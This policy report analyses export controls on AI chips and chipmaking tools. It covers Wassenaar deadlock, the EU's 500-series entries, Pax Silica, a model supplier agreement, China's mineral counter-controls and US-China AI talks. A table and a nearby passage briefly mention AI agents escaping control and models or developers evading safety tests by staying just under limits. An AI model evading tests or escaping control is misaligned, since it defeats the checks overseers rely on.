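A precise control list prevents arguments about whether a product is covered, but it goes out of date and shows designers what to avoid. Wassenaar also grades items by sensitivity. Even its vague phrase "extreme vigilance" can affect national law. According to an archived US government page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, the United States responded to the phrase by removing the most sensitive items from five of its licence exceptions, apart from certain exports to the EU, Japan and Canada.

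All four export control regimes let each member make its own licensing decisions. This makes joining easy, but one member can approve a buyer that another refuses, even when both use the same control list. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group limit this discretion by agreeing in advance how to treat the most dangerous items. A chip agreement could copy the nuclear group's inspection requirement and allow large clusters only at sites that accept inspection.

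Members send each other denial notices so that a buyer refused in one country cannot try another without that country knowing. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse, but a member that approves an "essentially identical" sale within three years of the refusal has to tell the others, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. By then the goods may have arrived. The other regimes have a no-undercut rule, under which a member consults the government that refused before approving such a sale, though it can still approve the sale afterwards.

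Competitors also learn from denial notices that a customer is looking for a supplier. Without a no-undercut rule, a careless member can then make the sale that another member refused.

**Catch-all clauses** are end-use controls on unlisted items. They help against products designed to fall just below a threshold, like the H20, but members apply them unevenly because their evidence about buyers differs. The Australia Group excludes catch-all refusals from its no-undercut rule. A chip agreement that copied this exclusion would have a serious gap, because the November 2026 control on data centres is an end-use control. If BIS refused a licence under that control, another supplier could approve the same sale without consulting anyone.

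States outside the agreement can formally follow its rules, as the MTCR and the Australia Group allow. This extends the reach of the controls without giving those states a veto. Because these states have no vote on the rules they enforce, members have to offer them something else.

### Consensus after the invasion of Ukraine

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) list both Russia and Ukraine as participants. Both countries must agree to any change in the control list, and this has remained true since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

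The memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 8 September 2025 says the regimes made few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) says Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine. Outsiders can't confirm each veto or rule out that other members also had doubts about some items.

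No official list of blocked items is public. The closest substitute is a set of entries the EU added on its own in 2025. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes them as items that EU member states supported but that were blocked at the multilateral level. They include quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance.

Russia has a direct reason to object to new Wassenaar entries, because it would usually lose European supplies of any item added. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of everything on the EU's dual-use list, with some exceptions, and most of that list comes from multilateral export control regimes such as Wassenaar.

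Wassenaar members can still agree on some things. In the fields Wassenaar covers, the changes that the EU's 2026 update took from the export control regimes mostly loosen old limits. For example, the threshold for one common kind of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the threshold for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The Australia Group, which Russia has never joined, tightened its control on machines that make DNA, which now covers those that can build chains of more than 500 bases, down from 1,500. One would expect this contrast if Russia were blocking additions to Wassenaar's lists, although members may also have had good technical reasons to relax the laser limits.

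Members cannot realistically expel Russia, because Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and they could create one only by consensus. Leaving to found a new body would put at risk a list that 42 states already use. Most Western suppliers have stayed and added matching controls to their own laws.

### The American exception for matching controls

On 6 September 2024 the United States put new controls on certain quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items that Wassenaar had not listed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the controls followed extensive discussions with other governments, several of which had adopted consistent rules.

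A listed item needs a licence for every destination. BIS presumes approval for a group that covers most Wassenaar members, presumes refusal for countries such as China, and judges the rest case by case. But if a country has adopted an equivalent control on the item, exporters can ship it there under a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC).

A government therefore joins one item at a time by changing its own law, and only the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether the foreign rule is close enough. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows this process for metal 3D printers. Italy and the United Kingdom qualified on the first day, Finland 11 days later, and Norway on 1 November. France qualified for cryogenic chips, which work at the very low temperatures that quantum computers need, but not for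 the signal amplifiers in the same entry, so an American company could send the chips to France without a licence but needed one for the amplifiers.

This arrangement removes the veto and rewards governments that adopt matching rules. It also produces a patchwork of rules, and the exception itself does not require members to report refusals or consult before undercutting each other. The 2024 rule applied the exception to some chipmaking tools and to technology for a new type of transistor, but not to finished AI chips. American law also requires BIS to keep trying to add the items to the regime's list.

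### The EU's list

Several EU countries, including France, the Netherlands and Germany, responded to the deadlock with their own national lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that any member state can require a licence for an item on another's list. This lets governments respond quickly, but exporters face different rules in different countries until every government acts.

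EU law lets the Commission add items to the common control list if they match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export control regimes. In May 2025 all the member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though Wassenaar had not adopted them. The Commission added the items as a new "500 series", which took effect on 15 November 2025.

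A second round followed. Member states reported more commitments on 15 April 2026, and the new entries took effect on 20 November, a day after the US rule on remote access. The 2025 list covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The 2026 list also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Nvidia's A100 shows the difference. Its TPP of 4,990 kept it below the first limit, but its die measures 826 mm², so its density is

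4,990 / 826 ≈ 6.0

and since November exporters have needed a licence to send it out of the EU. The H20 is not on the European list either.

European and American limits are now close. The main differences are that the new EU entries have no equivalent of the American lower tier and leave out chips with a TPP from 4,800 up to 6,000 and a density below 5.92. Few AI chips come from European factories, so the EU's additions for chipmaking tools probably matter more. They include equipment for inspecting the masks used in EUV lithography and for cleaning wafers one at a time.

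The EU's method replaces a consensus of 42 states, including Russia, with agreement among 27. That is much easier to reach, but one reluctant EU government could still hold up the commitments that a new entry depends on. National authorities also keep their discretion over licences, so Dutch and American officials can use almost the same list and decide differently about the same Chinese fab.

Other countries can adopt the same controls without taking part in the decision. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that Norway, which aligns its list with the EU's, will adopt the new entries. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reported similar British plans after the 2025 update.

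### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, in late 2025. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* lists the United States and eight partners at the start. The partnership had 24 members by June 2026, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries*. Taiwan takes part but has not signed the declaration. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes a joint statement by the American and Taiwanese de facto embassies in which Taiwan endorsed the project.

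The partnership grew quickly partly because it requires little of its members. Protecting sensitive technology is one of its aims, but investment, minerals and manufacturing get at least as much attention. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

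On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They called the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and defined these technologies broadly, to include chips, software, knowledge and the means of production. They also resolved to set up working groups, including one on security and resilience. The declaration contains no control list and no rule on reporting refusals or consulting before a sale. It is therefore soft on all three of Abbott and Snidal's measures, whereas Wassenaar is at least precise.

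Of the five main supplier states, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica by June but is not among the ten signatories. Singapore signed, and four days later the United States added it to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Membership evidently does not currently give a country easier access.

The partnership could still become the basis for something stronger. A project called Pax Pass is meant to pre-approve and verify valuable AI cargo that members ship through Panama, and similar records for servers would help trace diversion. The security working group could also draft a common list. But many members joined for investment and may resist requests to turn customers away.

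### Two proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, not individual companies, for meeting agreed standards of AI oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where other countries can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short.

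*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and work together to keep non-members from undermining either commitment. Their tools would include export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The proposals differ most in how a non-member could change its status. In Trager and colleagues' plan, a country gets market access and chips once it meets the standard, regardless of its alliances, so China could in principle qualify. O'Keefe's plan starts with a political coalition and relies more on the benefits the coalition can share. Both differ from current American policy, which restricts China because it is a rival. Selling chips to China once it was certified would fit a policy meant to prevent accidents and misuse, but not one meant to keep the largest possible lead.

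Trager and colleagues' import ban would be difficult to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether a foreign AI system helped design a shoe. Withholding chips is more practical, since officials can count them. O'Keefe's coalition depends on its members' willingness to keep sharing benefits, even though this means giving up money or commercial advantage. If they stop, countries outside the coalition have less reason to accept its rules.

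### A model agreement for chips

A short agreement among the main suppliers could combine parts of these arrangements. The numbers in this draft are starting points for negotiation.

1. This understanding is political and creates no legal obligations. Each participant carries it out through its own law.
2. The founding participants are the export licensing authorities of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Another authority may join if its territory makes, ships or hosts large quantities of listed items and no more than one participant objects.
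3. Annex A lists AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools by technical threshold. Annex B names the destinations for which participants presume refusal, and any quantities they have agreed to allow.
4. Any participant may propose a change to Annex A. After 60 days it takes effect among those that accept it, provided they account for at least 90% of world exports of the item. Every entry lapses after two years unless participants with the same share renew it.
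5. Each participant decides its own licences. It also requires a licence for unlisted chips if the exporter knows they will serve a large data centre used by companies from an Annex B destination.
6. A participant reports every refusal to the others within 14 days, with the buyer, item, quantity and reason.
7. For three years after a refusal, a participant consults the one that refused, and waits 30 days, before it approves comparable chips for the same buyer or its affiliates. This includes chips that the buyer would use remotely.
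8. A participant that plans to relax its policy towards an Annex B destination gives all the others 30 days to comment.
9. If a participant approves a sale over an objection, it explains why. The others may then match the sale or suspend licence-free trade with that participant in the item.
10. Participants that apply an entry trade the item with each other without licences. An outside state gets the same treatment, and warnings about suspicious buyers, if it applies the entry and reports its refusals.
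11. All participants but one may together suspend the remaining participant from votes and shared information.
12. If non-participants come to supply more than 10% of world exports of an item, the participants meet within 60 days to invite them in, change the entry or drop it.

The second article refers to licensing authorities because several participants do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan could join through an exchange of statements, as it did with Pax Silica.

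### Testing the draft

Suppose first that the participants propose a tighter limit on memory and the Netherlands objects. Dutch companies make none of this memory, so the other participants easily pass the 90% threshold and the limit takes effect without the Dutch. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which requires consensus, the same objection would have blocked the limit.

If South Korea objects instead, the proposal fails, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. This veto covers only items that the others can't control without South Korea. The other participants can offer South Korea something in return for its support, or the United States can use the foreign direct product rule and accept the resentment. The 90% condition also keeps participants from giving up sales for a control that one large supplier would defeat. Its main weakness is that participants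 would argue about how to measure a supplier's share, which can differ considerably between units, value and TPP.

The next event is a member selling what another member has refused to sell. Suppose BIS refuses a licence to export 20,000 chips to a data-centre company in Thailand, and the company orders them through a Japanese server maker. Japan learns of the refusal within 14 days and has to consult before approving the sale. If Japan approves it anyway, the United States can require licences for its chip exports to Japan until the two settle the dispute. This would hurt American chip designers too, so Japan might doubt that the United States would do it. The rule works best when the second government did not know why the first had refused, which may be the most common case.

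The United States is harder to restrain. A 30-day comment period would have fit between Trump's announcement of the H200 sales and the January licensing rule, and the allies could have used it to object to the double standard over chips and chipmaking machines. A normal no-undercut rule does not cover this complaint, since a lithography machine and an H200 are different items. The eighth article would let the allies raise the complaint before the decision, but not stop the sale.

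The two-year expiry gives participants such as the Netherlands more influence. When the entry for lithography machines comes up for renewal, the Dutch government can refuse unless Washington limits its own chip sales. The expiry also makes the agreement less stable, because a mishandled dispute could end a control that everyone still wants. Participants could reduce this risk by giving entries different expiry dates, so that they never renegotiate the whole list at once.

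The last event is the arrival of an outside supplier. Suppose a country has been buying 98% of its AI chips from participants, and a new supplier reduces that to 85%. Under the formula for easily replaced goods given earlier, losing access to the participants' chips would have multiplied the country's import price index by 2.2 before the new supplier arrived, but would multiply it by only 1.5 afterward, so the participants' threat to withhold chips is much weaker.

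At the review, the participants should base their response on where the supplier gets its own inputs. If a new chip designer in India has its chips made at TSMC, Taiwan can apply its existing foundry checks, and the participants can offer India licence-free trade if it matches their control list. If the supplier is Huawei, the participants cannot expect China to help enforce controls aimed at China. They can keep restricting the memory and tools that Huawei lacks, and drop limits on the chips that Huawei already sells in quantity to third countries.

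Once Huawei can make competitive chips without foreign memory or machines, controls on those inputs stop working too. The participants could still limit how many of their own chips reach China, but they would need China's cooperation to limit what other countries can buy.

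## Dealing with retaliation and drawing outside states in

A state that cannot buy AI chips can still retaliate against the states that refuse to sell them. It can withhold materials they need, buy less from them, investigate their companies or keep out their inspectors. A host country such as Malaysia would find it easiest to keep out inspectors. China can do all four, and since 2023 it has built export controls that resemble the American ones.

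### China's counter-controls

China retaliates mainly by restricting mineral exports. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, and is the leading producer of germanium. Gallium is used in power electronics and radio chips, germanium in infrared optics and optical fibre, and antimony in flame retardants and ammunition.

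China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. That December, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned sales of all three to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies brought the metals in through third countries. Chips have also reached China through third countries despite the American controls.

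In April 2025 China answered President Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors and weapons. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, says the resulting disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. China agreed to ease its retaliation after tariff talks in Geneva that May. It went ahead with the easing even while protesting against new BIS guidance on Huawei's chips, according to the Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend*.

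The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further, because they reached goods made outside China. They came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to listed companies' affiliates, and they borrowed from American law. Certain foreign-made magnets and other products would have needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese material made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual American threshold is 25%. Another provision, similar to the American foreign direct product rule, covered rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese technology. China also said it would review case by case any exports meant for advanced chipmaking or for AI with potential military uses.

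Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule. China suspended the October rules before their provisions on foreign goods took effect. It then suspended the ban on the three minerals. The table shows what remained in early December 2026.

| Chinese control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
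|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Licences for antimony | September 2024 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rules on rare earths and batteries | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
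| Licences for certain legged robots | November 2026 | Takes effect on 29 December |

### What China did when the suspension fell due

On 23 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had extended their trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as hoping for "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". Eight weeks later the US Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke the two leaders' understandings and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists".

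On 24 November the ministry extended China's suspension of the mineral ban by two months. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so China could then have retaliated by letting it expire. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stressed that China had not eliminated its export controls and that general licensing requirements remained.

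The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives several reasons for China's restraint. Xi wants calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Beijing also wants to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was "having some patience" because American agencies had different practices, but that China could still act later.

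Six days after the extension, China announced the robot controls. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls them a tit-for-tat response to restrictions the United States placed on foreign robots in July. The Chinese controls may have little to do with chips. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) says China gave advance notice to the countries with which it holds export control talks and justified requiring licences partly by citing its non-proliferation duties.

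Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. China has to decide whether to reimpose the October rules by 10 January and the mineral ban by 27 January. Existing data centres with large Chinese customers need their US licences by 17 February. Because both Chinese decisions come first, a threat to reimpose the controls could still affect how BIS treats the licence applications.

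Other events could upset this timetable. The US government announced in late November that it planned a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and the annual defence bill may contain new restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools.

### How far each side can go

The truce rests partly on a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). American officials complain that rare-earth magnets arrive too slowly, and China says the November rule violated the bargain.

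Both sides have a lot to lose. The same article cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that before the rule, China was on course to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% through smuggling. If China cut off minerals in response, it could lose tariff relief and give Washington a reason to enforce the chip rule harshly. The United States backed down in the 2025 trade war partly because of China's export controls.

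A factory without magnets may stop within weeks, while a developer without new chips can keep using its old ones and falls behind gradually. China's threat is therefore better suited to a short crisis. It may also fade sooner, because other countries already know how to refine gallium and make magnets, and mostly need money and several years to expand production. Each government weakens its leverage by using it too often, as Clayton and colleagues' work on economic coercion predicts.

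A coalition can reduce its exposure to retaliation before it tightens controls. The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year. At an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram, a two-year stockpile would cost about $40 million, less than the price of 1,400 H100s. Magnets are harder to stockpile because manufacturers need many shapes and grades. China can retaliate against whichever partner is least prepared, so suppliers should agree to share stocks, and perhaps losses, before they adopt common controls.

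Stockpiles limit the damage from retaliation but don't bring outside states into the controls. To get an outside state to apply controls itself, a coalition has to offer something that state wants or threaten something it fears. Governments have managed this before with nuclear and missile technology, with uneven results.

### The Soviet Union and nuclear exports

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States invited the other main nuclear suppliers to agree on common export rules. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London in 1975 and founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

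The Soviet Union needed little persuasion. It regretted having helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, and it feared a West German bomb. It already required many foreign users of Soviet reactor fuel to send the spent fuel back. In the London talks it favoured making buyers accept inspection of all their nuclear work. France and West Germany, US allies with reactors to sell, resisted, and the group did not adopt that rule until 1992.

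The group's 1978 guidelines required inspection of supplied items and restraint in selling the most sensitive technology. Moscow broadly followed them, and it insisted on inspections when it sold India heavy water, a material used in some reactors, in the late 1970s. Later, it had commercial reasons to loosen its restraint. In 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India two reactors, and Russia relied on that agreement to exempt the sale from the 1992 rule. In 2001 Russia shipped India reactor fuel over the objections of most of the group.

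The West was restricting computer exports to the Soviet Union throughout the London talks. Moscow accepted common nuclear rules anyway, because it did not want more nuclear states on its borders.

### China's missile pledges

China had less reason of its own to restrict missile exports. Pakistan was a friend and a customer, and a better-armed Pakistan kept India preoccupied. The United States therefore used sanctions and rewards to try to persuade China to restrict them.

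In 1991 the United States penalised two Chinese companies for supplying missile technology to Pakistan and restricted exports of fast computers and satellite parts to China. In February 1992 China promised in writing to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and the United States lifted the penalties the next month. It imposed new penalties in August 1993 after concluding that China had sent Pakistan equipment for the M-11 missile.

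Part of the dispute was over whether the M-11 fell under the regime's strictest rules, which covered missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, which appeared to put it outside those rules, but it could fly farther with a lighter warhead. In October 1994 China accepted that a missile's "inherent capability" counted and promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the limit. The United States again lifted its sanctions.

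Washington offered more in 1998, including wider cooperation in space, if China joined the regime. China said only that it was studying the idea. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles and to publish a missile export control list. In return, the United States waived sanctions for past transfers and said it would resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets.

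China issued the list in August 2002, but American officials had already sanctioned another Chinese company in 2001 for helping Pakistan, and the satellite launches did not resume. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004. The members could not agree to admit it, largely because the United States believed Chinese companies were still selling missile technology.

China kept its promise on complete missiles much better than its promises on parts and technical help. Even its record on complete missiles is disputed, since press reports say it delivered ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2007. Still, China had no comprehensive missile export law in 1992 and had one by 2002. Beijing could also complain that it changed its law without getting the launches or the membership.

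### India's exception

India got a better deal in July 2005, when President George W. Bush offered it civilian nuclear trade even though it had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear plants, open the civilian ones to international inspectors, continue its pause in testing and align its export control lists with those of the nuclear and missile regimes.

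The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to exempt India from its inspection rule. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others held out for conditions, and the group agreed only in September 2008, after India publicly repeated its commitment to a moratorium on nuclear testing. The United States then backed Indian membership of all four export control regimes. Three had admitted India by early 2018, but China has led the opposition in the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself.

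India has mostly done what it promised. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and by the end of 2014 it had placed under inspection the 14 power reactors it had named. But it kept eight other reactors out, and critics argue that imported fuel left more domestic uranium for bombs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exception for India also encouraged Pakistan to ask for the same terms, and China went on to sell Pakistan more reactors despite the group's rule.

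India's path is probably the best model for Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, which want access to chips and some say over the rules. A coalition could offer a country easier licences once it adopts its own controls, and a vote on the rules after it has enforced them for a few years. If the coalition published conditions that any country could meet, these countries would also have less reason to resent the UAE's easier terms.

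### Which AI interests overlap

The Soviet case suggests starting with harms that China fears for its own reasons. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists attacks on infrastructure, help with bioweapons and AI agents that escape control. The missile case shows that it matters whether outsiders can see a breach.

| Possible shared aim | Why both might want it | How easily each could check the other |
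|---|---|---|
| Keep models that help design pathogens from terrorists | An epidemic would spread to both countries | Easily if a developer publishes the weights, hardly at all if it shares them privately |
| Stop criminals from stealing weights | Either country could be the victim | Poorly, and each government may want to steal from the other |
| Avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a state attack | Either might retaliate by mistake | Partly, by comparing records after an incident |
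| Keep people in charge of major military operations | A machine's error could start a war | Hardly at all before a war |

A pledge not to publish the weights of certain dangerous models looks most promising, because anyone would notice a breach. Deciding which models count would be difficult. Developers could keep a model's score just under a published limit, as China did with the M-11 missile's advertised range, or a model could test as safe and become dangerous after further training. The two governments would need similar tests and some agreement on how hard testers should try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities.

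Competition between the United States and China also makes it harder for them to cooperate against terrorists. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who sees the other country's models as the threat will have trouble treating that country as a partner.

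### What the 2026 talks produced

The first AI dialogue between the US and China took place in September, when Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. It was part of the existing trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Because the same two officials deal with both tariffs and AI risks, they can more easily exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but trade disputes can also disrupt the AI talks.

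After the leaders met in Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

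Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that a person must be involved in any major military operation. This went beyond a November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

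UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next full session would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result.

The announced agreements contain no limit on publishing weights, no security standard for developers and no commitment on chips. They also leave the incident channel vague. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by AFP, asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident and who would answer on each side. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That topic would be closest to their shared interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so a binding standard seems unlikely soon.

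### Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement?

Those who think the controls hinder agreement can point to China's habit of tying one dispute to another. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials describe the chip rules as an attempt to hold back their industry, and they may see an American safety proposal as another. The controls also encourage China to build a chip industry that no coalition can restrict. Once it has one, the United States will have less to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

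The opposite view is that China negotiates because the controls hurt. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said in a syndicated report on NDTV that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" before the Miami summit. A lead in chips may also make Washington more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American position gives him room to discuss AI, though Chan thinks a grand bargain is very unlikely.

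The events of November support part of each argument. China kept the truce and met Trump three days after the US released its new rule, so chip controls do not automatically end cooperation. The controls have apparently given China a reason to keep talking about trade, but there is no public record so far of China promising anything on AI safety in exchange for chips. Bessent also presented the military understanding as separate from competition.

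Export controls could draw China in only if Washington is willing to relax something China wants. The H200 chip is a poor offer because China has held back its own companies' purchases of it. In 2025 Beijing reportedly asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, but a shortage of that memory is currently the main limit on Chinese chip output. Access to rented compute might be a better concession, because the United States could grant it in limited amounts and withdraw it if China broke its promise.

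Washington could let Chinese companies rent twice the November limit at inspected data centres. In return, China would require developers to test models for pathogen design before publishing their weights. A dangerous release would be visible, and BIS could restore the old limit within weeks. China would want protection too, given how the satellite launches ended, so the agreement should define a breach and specify how long the concession lasts.

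Such an exchange becomes harder if Congress writes more of the controls into law, because a president can offer to relax only the controls he has power over. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States was not seeking China's "strangulation" and remained open to a bargain, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). China has more reason to believe this if Washington says which controls it would lift and what it wants China to do in return.

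## What earlier technology controls achieved

Controls on AI chips are recent, so most of the evidence on partial regimes comes from older controls. Since 1949, governments have tried to keep computers, missiles, nuclear equipment, drones, encryption software and satellites from rivals while at least one capable supplier stayed outside the regime. Researchers have measured the results differently, for example by how many years the target lagged or how many weapons programmes ended, so their findings cannot simply be combined.

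### CoCom's members and the neutral states

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It lasted until 1994. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 review of American policy, describes CoCom as an informal body without a treaty. Its members by then were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

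CoCom was informal, but it bound its members more tightly than Wassenaar does today. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc usually needed every other member's consent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that the United States used this veto most often. Adding or removing items also required unanimity. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* supported unanimity for additions but not for removals, because governments would laxly enforce controls they no longer believed in. Members took ten years to agree on which computers to deny the Soviet military.

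Machine tool sales after 1994 suggest that the veto mattered. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to Chinese users, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The magazine represents an industry that lost the orders, but such a wide gap could not have lasted if the United States had still been able to block European sales.

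Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom because they were neutral, though both made goods the Soviet bloc wanted. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) uses government archives to trace how the United States got both to restrict their exports anyway. Washington delayed strategic materials that Sweden needed, and in June 1951 Sweden unofficially agreed not to re-export American strategic goods and to avoid selling its own to the bloc where possible. Switzerland offered to hold its strategic exports at their 1949–50 level, but the United States blocked Swiss purchases until the Swiss orally agreed to a lower level.

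Finland was too close to the Soviet Union to go as far. It helped stop re-exports of Western goods but kept selling the Soviets its own ships and copper. Jensen-Eriksen finds that fear of American retaliation explains only part of the neutral countries' cooperation, since several of their governments also saw the Soviet Union as a threat. Secrecy also helped, because these governments could keep claiming an independent policy.

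The allies accepted an embargo on militarily useful goods more readily than an effort to hurt the Soviet economy as a whole, a distinction drawn in Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the standard history of CoCom. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States restricted equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including foreign-made equipment with American parts. Britain and France barred their companies from complying. According to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991), the dispute made allies suspicious of American motives for years, and no other country afterwards agreed to intrusive checks on how buyers used dual-use goods. The Dutch have raised much the same objection to the MATCH Act.

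### How far the Soviet Union lagged

The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* estimated in 1987 that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. The Soviet Union had nevertheless made an enormous effort to get round the controls. Documents that a KGB officer passed to France showed that between 1976 and 1980 Soviet agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests for Western equipment and documents, about half of the total. Some 70% of the items were under export control.

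Leaks on this scale did not close the gap because a smuggled computer is of little help in manufacturing more of them. The 1987 panel noted that American companies needed a lot of care and time to copy their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even when they had every manufacturing detail. The exception was what the panel called keystone equipment, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a few of these machines could produce large quantities of other hardware.

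The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) found that Soviet factories were still making enhanced copies of the IBM 370 and of minicomputers from the Digital Equipment Corporation. Soviet officials admitted that their chip industry could no longer make the components needed to keep copying.

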